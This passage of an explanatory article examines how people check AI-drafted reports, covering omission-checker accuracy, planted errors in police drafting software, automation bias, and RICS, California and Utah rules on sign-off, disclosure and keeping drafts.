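Both methods still miss most omissions. They do worst when a fact is missing from its proper section but appears elsewhere in the note. The multi-step checker caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind, and the single prompt caught four. A similar omission in a survey would be mentioning the crack on the summary page but not in the section on gutters.

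Checking a list of facts can also miss inventions. The multi-step version scored only 0.66 on pairs with added or altered content, because an invented smoke-alarm test, for example, doesn't remove any fact from the draft. A firm using it would need another checker for false statements. The single prompt scored 0.98 on the same pairs.

### Results on commercial notes

Fox and colleagues then tried both methods, with the same thresholds as before, on 261 notes from their census of commercial scribes. Their panel had confirmed an omission in 87 of these and found no confirmed error in the other 174.

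| Checker | Flagged, notes with a confirmed omission | Flagged, notes with no confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, any critical fact absent | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, score below 10 | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both rates rose sharply because real notes leave out many facts, while each flawed benchmark note had only one deliberate omission. Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 notes and 154 have an omission, the rate in the census. At the rates in the table, the multi-step checker would flag about 80 of those 154 notes and 190 of the other 846, so about 70% of its flags would be false alarms.

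That is probably too pessimistic, because the panel was strict and some of the notes it cleared may have omissions that a clinician would want to correct. Still, the benchmark's false alarm rate of 2.7% doesn't apply to ordinary notes. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold for these notes, the prompt caught 32.2% of those with a confirmed omission and raised false alarms on 5.2% of the others. They did not reset the multi-step version's threshold. A surveying firm would likewise have to check a batch of its own drafts by hand before choosing a threshold.

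The multi-step checker was better at explaining omissions than at flagging them. At its threshold, it flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of those its explanation named the same missing fact as the panel. The researchers matched the facts by their wording, so the count of 34 is approximate.

All of these consultations had a transcript. A surveyor's typed notes are shorter, so they would produce a shorter list of facts, which should be easier to check. But the list would leave out anything she only photographed, unless the software could interpret the pictures.

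### Blanks and flying squirrels

Some police drafting software is designed to make officers read the draft more carefully. Axon instructs its model to leave a marked blank when a report needs a detail the model doesn't have, such as a suspect's height or what the scene looked like. The company describes the blanks as both a proofreading safeguard and a way to reduce invented content. Truleo's Field Notes prompts officers for details that suit the type of incident. On a domestic call, according to the COPS Office, these include any children, their names and birth dates, and any injuries.

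A survey tool could do the same with "the [north/south/east/west] gutter is cracked". This would be safer than letting the model guess from a close-up photograph. But the surveyor might also guess when she fills in the blank, especially if she opens the draft a week later, so she should be able to enter "not recorded" or "not inspected".

Police departments can also have Draft One insert obvious errors. Stanley gives the example of a flying squirrel entering the scene. Officers must remove these errors before they can submit the report, according to *Reporting Live*, an Officer.com interview about the product. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that most departments don't want the feature.

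The Summit County Sheriff's Office used Draft One during a free trial. In a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, an official named Talbot said the inserted errors "really forced the deputy to go through, read the report" and correct it. But the office stopped using the software when the trial ended.

This testimony comes from one customer and doesn't show whether deputies found more of the genuine errors. The accounts from Axon, which sells the safeguards, and EFF, which campaigns against the product, don't show this either. EFF points out that officers can quickly delete the blanks. It also found that, on at least three occasions, a software bug had let officers bypass safeguards against submitting unread reports.

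An officer who deletes a planted reference to a flying squirrel has at least read that sentence. But officers could learn to skim for absurdities, and the invented threat in the Australian case was plausible. To test whether officers check the facts, departments need to plant errors that look like real ones, such as a wrong street or an altered quotation. Planting these is more dangerous, because someone has to make sure that none remain in the submitted report.

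Plausible planted errors could also help a firm estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. Suppose a surveyor finds eight of ten planted errors and also corrects four real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, she catches about 80% of the errors, so the draft probably had

4 ÷ 0.8 = 5

real errors, and one is still there. Flying squirrels would make this estimate far too optimistic, since almost anyone who reads the sentence will notice them.

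### A crack that nobody recorded

All four kinds of checking software depend on what the surveyor recorded or what the draft contains. Suppose she saw the crack in the gutter but was interrupted before she could note or photograph it, and the draft rates the gutters green and doesn't mention a crack. The report can pass every check, because the photograph rule doesn't apply, no passage contradicts another, and a list of facts drawn from her notes doesn't include the crack. Nearly a quarter of the bridge inspectors in the FHWA study left a gap like this in their notes.

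Errors and gaps in the record can also cause the software to flag correct statements. If the surveyor typed "S gutter" by mistake and later corrects the draft to "north", a program that compares the two will report a conflict. It will do the same if she remembers the musty cellar, which she left out of her notes, and adds a sentence about it. If she deleted every flagged statement, she would remove her own observations from the report. She can reduce this risk by adding her corrections and memories to the field record before she runs the checker.

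Blanks can sometimes prompt a surveyor to recall something she didn't record. For example, "Any damp or smell in the cellar?" might remind her that it smelled musty. But the designer has to think of the question first, and no list of questions will cover everything a surveyor might notice in a house.

### Text without a flag

Shen and colleagues write that AI assistance changes the radiologist's work "from exhaustive manual proofreading to alert-based verification". They consider this an advantage, particularly for tired staff in an emergency department. This shift could also lead reviewers to neglect everything the software hasn't flagged. Their experiment did not test that risk, because the radiologists and the model checked the reports separately.

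The closest evidence comes from the Nottingham mammography study, in which the median reader found 71% of the cancers the AI missed when working alone, but only 39% with the AI's marks on the screen. This suggests people may search less well where software gives no warning, at least in images.

A rough calculation shows when this would matter for a draft. Suppose the surveyor finds one-third of omissions by herself and the multi-step checker finds 24.6%, as it did on the benchmark. If she corrects everything it rightly flags and reads the rest as carefully as before, together they find

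0.246 + 0.754 × 0.333 ≈ 0.50,

or about half. If she reads only the flagged text, they find 24.6%, which is worse than having no checker.

If her detection rate on unflagged text fell by the same proportion as in the mammography study, from 33% to about 18%, the combined rate would be 38%, still slightly better than without the software. A surveyor who normally finds half of the omissions would do worse with the software, because her rate on unflagged text would fall to about 27% and the combined rate would be 45%. A careful reviewer therefore has more to lose from relying on flags. This assumes that the omissions the software misses are no harder for a person to find than the ones it flags, which may not be true.

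The surveyor can avoid some of this risk by finishing her own comparison before she looks at any flags, so that they don't direct her attention. She might still read less carefully because she knows a second check is coming. A firm could test for this by planting errors in practice drafts and comparing how many its surveyors find unaided before and after it introduces the software.

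## Rules on sign-off, disclosure and keeping the draft

Professionals largely decide for themselves how to check a draft. The rules deal mainly with who takes responsibility for the report, what readers are told about the software, and whether anyone must keep the original draft. The RICS standard for surveyors covers responsibility and disclosure. California and Utah have passed similar rules for AI-drafted police reports, and California also requires police to keep the draft.

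### What a surveyor has to put in writing

The RICS standard applies to AI output that has a material impact on the surveying service. RICS's examples include text that makes up all or a significant part of an opinion, so an AI-drafted home survey almost certainly qualifies. RICS takes its standards into account in disciplinary cases and believes judges are likely to do the same.

The surveyor must decide whether the output is reliable and record the decision in writing. She must list her assumptions and her main concerns, giving the reason for each concern and whether anything could lessen it. She must then conclude whether the output can reasonably be used for its purpose. A qualified, named surveyor who accepts responsibility for using the output must prepare this written record or supervise whoever does.

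For the 1930s house, the surveyor might write that she assumed her typed notes were complete. Her main concern is that the tool doesn't read photographs, so she compared all sixty with the draft. She also found that the draft described a roof void she never entered, and she concludes that the draft can be used once corrected.

She could also write much less, saying only that she assumes the tool works as well as it did on her last ten houses, that her one concern is wrong measurements, that reading the draft carefully lessens this concern, and that the draft is fit to use. This seems to include everything RICS requires, yet she could have written it without opening her notes. RICS expects professional scepticism, which includes "critically assessing evidence relied on", but it doesn't specify which evidence she must look at.

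RICS describes the document as a conduct standard that doesn't cover the detailed use of particular tools. That is probably why it has no procedure for comparing a draft with site notes and no requirement to keep the draft. A firm can add these to the written policy it must already have on how human judgement interacts with AI. The policy could require surveyors to list their findings before opening the draft, then check that each one appears in it.

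Under the data rules, firms must get written consent from the people affected before uploading private or confidential data to an AI system, and must take reasonable steps to make sure the upload poses no unacceptable risk. A surveyor's notes may include what the owner told her, and her photographs may show the owner's possessions. If she removes this material before uploading, the tool has less information to draft from, so she has more to add afterwards.

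### What the buyer learns

Before using AI, firms must tell clients in writing when and why they will use it. The contract must set out how a client can contest the use of AI, seek redress or, where possible, opt out. Clients can also ask for written information about the firm's decisions on the output's reliability.

A buyer could therefore find out that the surveyor was worried about the unread photographs. But the standard doesn't entitle the buyer to see the draft, so the buyer can't check what the surveyor changed.

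If the surveyor decides that a draft can't reasonably be used, she must tell the client so, with her reasons or a summary of them. This requirement could discourage her from reaching that conclusion, because she may find it easier to call a poor draft usable and rewrite most of it.

### Objections from surveyors

RICS consulted on a draft of the standard in March and April 2025 and published the main objections, with its working group's replies, in its *Basis for Conclusions* (2025). The consultation drew 71 respondents. Of those who answered a question about using AI in surveying work, 53% said they used only general tools such as ChatGPT and 36% said they used no AI, so few of them can have had much experience with dedicated drafting software. On another question, 61% agreed that the expectations were realistic.

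The working group rejected a suggestion that a clear disclaimer should be enough when a surveyor shares AI-generated content. It called disclaimers "wholly inappropriate" here because every client should receive human judgement, even those who accept the disclaimer. This is a strong reply, since buyers pay for a survey largely because they can't assess the house themselves. Warning them that a statement about the roof timbers may be wrong doesn't help if they can't check it.

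Another objection was that existing sign-off procedures for valuations were sufficient. The group replied that an explicit sign-off makes the signing surveyor more likely to be informed and involved. RICS then added the requirement for a named surveyor, adapting it from those valuation procedures.

Some respondents wanted recognised outside auditors to check firms' use of AI. The group thought this would be too costly and would probably put firms off using AI, though a firm may request an audit. It also sees the required records as a tool for consistency and responsible use rather than for auditing. So a surveyor may write a reliability decision that nobody outside the firm ever checks against the house or the notes.

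Asked whether human error was a bigger problem than AI, the group answered that firms should already deal with human error through quality assurance, such as checking work. That answer is less convincing for AI drafts. Two people have thought about the house when a surveyor reviews a colleague's report, but the surveyor's review may be the only human check on an AI draft, and reviewers in experiments often miss errors.

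Another respondent doubted that the rules on reliance and assurance were adequate for the potential scale of the task. RICS discussed the comment with the group, but the published replies don't include an answer. The doubt matters most for firms that produce too many reports to examine each one.

### Thirty clean reports

RICS generally doesn't require a firm that automates its outputs or produces them in high volume to write a reliability decision for each one. Instead, the firm must check random dip samples at regular intervals, and it remains accountable for every output, sampled or not. RICS doesn't define "high volume" or specify how many outputs to sample, how often, or how many errors are acceptable.

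Suppose a large firm picks 30 reports at random, checks them thoroughly and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all its reports contain an error, the probability that all 30 are clean is

(1 − *p*)³⁰.

If 9.5% of the firm's reports had an error, a sample of 30 would still be clean about one time in twenty (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). With a clean sample, the firm can therefore rule out an error rate much above 10% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 5% or 8%. If it produces 1,000 reports a year, as many as 95 could contain an error.

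If the sample had one faulty report instead of none, the upper limit would rise to about 15%. The firm would need about 300 clean reports to lower the limit to 1%. Four clean quarterly samples of 30 would together lower it to 2.5%, but only if the error rate stayed the same all year. A software update in June, for example, could change the rate and make the spring samples irrelevant.

Smaller firms learn more from a sample of the same size because it covers a larger share of their work. If a firm wrote only 60 reports and checked 30 at random without finding an error, it could be 95% confident that no more than four of the 60 were faulty.

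These calculations assume that the person checking the sample finds every faulty report. If they find only half, the upper limit for the large firm doubles to 19%, and if they find a third, it rises to about 29%. A quick read-through of 30 reports is therefore much weaker evidence than a full comparison of each report with its notes.

The firm must also choose whether to sample the AI drafts, to measure how well the software performs, or the signed reports, to measure how many errors reach clients. To find out how many errors its surveyors catch, the firm has to keep the drafts and compare each one with the signed report.

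### Police reports in California and Utah

California's SB 524 became law on 10 October 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 524* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 524* gives the enacted text, which says police agencies must require officers to identify each AI program used and state prominently that the report was written fully or partly with AI. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct". The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also record who used the software and which footage the software drew on.

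The Utah Legislature's SB 180, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires AI-drafted police reports to include a disclaimer and a certification that the author has read and reviewed the report for accuracy. It does not require agencies to keep the draft.

| | RICS standard | California SB 524 | Utah SB 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 9 March 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 7 May 2025 |
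| What the professional confirms | The output can reasonably be used for its purpose | They reviewed the report and its facts are true and correct | They read and reviewed the report for accuracy |
| Who learns about the AI | The client, before the firm uses it | Anyone who reads the report | Anyone who reads the report |
| First draft | No duty to keep it | Kept as long as the official report | No duty to keep it |
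| Method for comparing the draft with the evidence | None | None | None |

The difference between Utah's and California's certifications matters when an officer reads a draft carefully but misses an invented threat, like the one in the Australian test case. In Utah, the officer has truthfully certified that they reviewed the report for accuracy, while in California, the officer has in good faith verified a fact that is false. California therefore puts more responsibility on the officer, but neither law requires the officer to watch the footage before signing.

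Utah's law applies to any generative AI and to other police records as well as reports. California's definition refers to software that drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictated report. A general chatbot that an officer types notes into may fall outside that definition, although its draft could contain the same kinds of errors.

Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have gone further by requiring agencies to publish which safeguards they used, such as planted errors or a minimum amount of editing, and whether officers could turn them off. According to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), the state Senate passed the bill 28 to 0. The House returned it on 6 March and it was filed, apparently without becoming law.

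### Why the first draft matters

In 2025, EFF reported that Draft One didn't save the drafts it wrote. Officers copied the text into their police reports, and the draft disappeared when they closed the browser window. There was then no record, apart from the officer's memory, of which words came from the software.

EFF gives the example of a person who says "yeah" only to show that they are listening. If the report treats this as agreement or a confession, a defence lawyer would want to know whether the software misread the remark or the officer changed its meaning. The footage can't settle that question, even if it shows that the report is wrong.

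An Axon product manager told police that the company didn't store the original draft "by design", because it didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. A colleague added that officers who use a word processor don't have to keep every version of a report. EFF replied that a word-processor draft has one author, whereas Axon's Draft One software generates text that the officer then edits.

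Axon's comparison is reasonable for the officer's own edits, since few people would want to preserve every half-finished sentence. It is much weaker for the untouched AI draft, which no officer wrote. California's law makes the same distinction, requiring agencies to keep the first draft, defined as text produced solely by AI, but not the versions in between. The law also provides that a draft isn't an officer's statement, which should make it harder for a lawyer to present the software's mistake as the officer's claim.

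Retained drafts would also let an agency measure how well its officers review them. Suppose it compares 50 drafts with the footage and finds 40 errors, ten of which are still in the signed reports. If the officers added no errors of their own, they removed 30 of the 40, or 75%. Without the drafts, the agency would know only about the remaining ten and couldn't tell whether officers had caught 30 of 40 errors or none of ten.

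After SB 524 passed, EFF noted that Axon would have to change Draft One or police would have to preserve the AI drafts themselves. Axon has since added an option, announced for December 2025 and described in its *Draft One User Guide* (2026), to keep and download the original AI draft. Axon offers the option only in the United States and says it supports new laws that require agencies to keep these drafts. An agency can also now produce a report of all its Draft One use, which EFF could not find a way to do in 2025.

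The option is off by default, so agencies in states without such a law may never turn it on. A second setting automatically deletes a draft once all the recordings it was based on have been deleted. Axon warns agencies not to use this setting if they must keep reports longer than recordings. A California agency that missed the warning and used the setting could break the law.

The saved draft doesn't always show where a statement came from. Before the software writes anything, officers can type or dictate extra details for it to include. Axon doesn't store these details, though its log shows that the officer provided some. If a saved draft describes a man reaching for his waistband and nobody mentions this on the recording, the officer may have added it or the software may have invented it. Keeping the audio of the officer's spoken account, as Stanley proposes, would show which happened.

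### What a signature can and can't do

The Boulder Police Department in Colorado acknowledges that Draft One's narratives can contain mistakes and relies on officers to check them and sign off on their accuracy. It also warns that drafts may be worse for chaotic incidents, long interviews and serious crimes. Officers may therefore have more to correct in some of the cases where a mistake could do the most harm.

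Even so, the case for personal responsibility is strong. Someone who is accountable for a mistake has a reason to look for it, and a buyer or defendant harmed by it knows whom to hold responsible. EFF worries that an officer who lies in a report could blame the software and face a lighter punishment. A signature makes that excuse harder to use. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* states that staff are responsible for the contents of any official report they generate, regardless of who or what drafted it.

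A signature decides who takes the blame for an error, but it may not help anyone find one. The physicians in Biro's message experiment sent replies to patients in their own role as doctors and still missed two-thirds of the errors. Some doctors in the dictation study signed notes that still had blanks. However, neither study had a comparison group that didn't have to send or sign anything, and such a group might have done even worse.

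Lijo's rule for deciding when to check suggests that both sides are partly right. If a surveyor's signature makes her liable for repairing the damp wall, she and the buyer both pay for a missed error, so an hour of checking is easier to justify. But a longer check won't recover a smell she has forgotten and never wrote down, and it won't help much if her firm has deleted her dictation. Making signers responsible works best when they also have the time and records to find mistakes.

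Some police agencies add a check before an officer can sign. In Phoenix, a trial of Draft One began on 1 October 2026 and is due to run until the end of the year. ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026) quotes councilwoman Ann O'Brien as saying that every draft contains a planted error that the officer must find before signing. The department plans to measure overtime, response times, arrests and the time officers spend writing. ABC15 doesn't list accuracy among the measures, so the trial may show that officers sign sooner without showing whether their reports are accurate.

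Agencies can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of a draft's words before submitting it. Axon counts moving words around as a change but doesn't count removing a planted error. An officer could therefore meet the target by reordering correct sentences while leaving a false one alone. If a draft was accurate, the officer would have to make pointless edits, which would make the edit record less useful for spotting careless reviewers.

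The standard statement that officers sign includes a promise to testify to the report's accuracy if needed. Officers can copy up to half of a draft in small pieces before the software asks them to sign. The copied text could contain several errors, although the agency's own rules may still require the officer to sign the finished report.

### How jurors judged a missed brain bleed

A court can use a signature to identify who is responsible for a report, but it may still ask how that person reached their conclusion. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes an experiment on this question published in Nature Health. The researchers asked 282 adults to judge an invented malpractice case online. In the case, a 50-year-old patient arrived at hospital with signs of a stroke, and a radiologist reported that a CT scan showed no brain bleed. An AI system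 had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. The patient then received a drug that made the bleed worse and suffered irreversible brain damage.

In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then with the AI's result, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times. Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (75%) after the single reading and in 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. The difference is 22 percentage points, plus or minus roughly 11 at 95% confidence. One sentence in AJMC's article reverses the result, but the article's counts are clear.

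In both versions, the radiologist made the same mistake despite the same warning, and the patient suffered the same injury, so participants were apparently judging how carefully the radiologist had worked. They may have seen the first reading as proof of independent thought, or reasoned that someone who looks twice and sees nothing has made an honest mistake.

That gives professionals a legal reason to record their own findings before they see the AI's, but doing so may not prevent errors. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, radiologists followed wrong AI advice about as often when they had made their own reading first.

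Liability could encourage professionals to defer to the software. AJMC cites earlier research in which participants were less likely to blame a radiologist for a wrong reading if the AI had made the same mistake. If real jurors think the same way, an unsure radiologist takes a greater legal risk by overruling the AI than by agreeing with it, which would add a financial motive to automation bias.

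The experiment is a limited guide to real trials because the participants read a short description of one case, without lawyers or expert witnesses to argue over it. The AI in that case detected the bleed, so the result doesn't show how jurors would treat a radiologist whose software had missed it too.

Unlike the AI's flag, which is a second opinion on the house, a survey draft is the surveyor's own unfinished report. If a buyer sued over the damp wall, a dated list of findings that included the high meter reading would show that the surveyor had inspected the chimney breast properly, but also that she knew about the damp when she signed a report that left it out.
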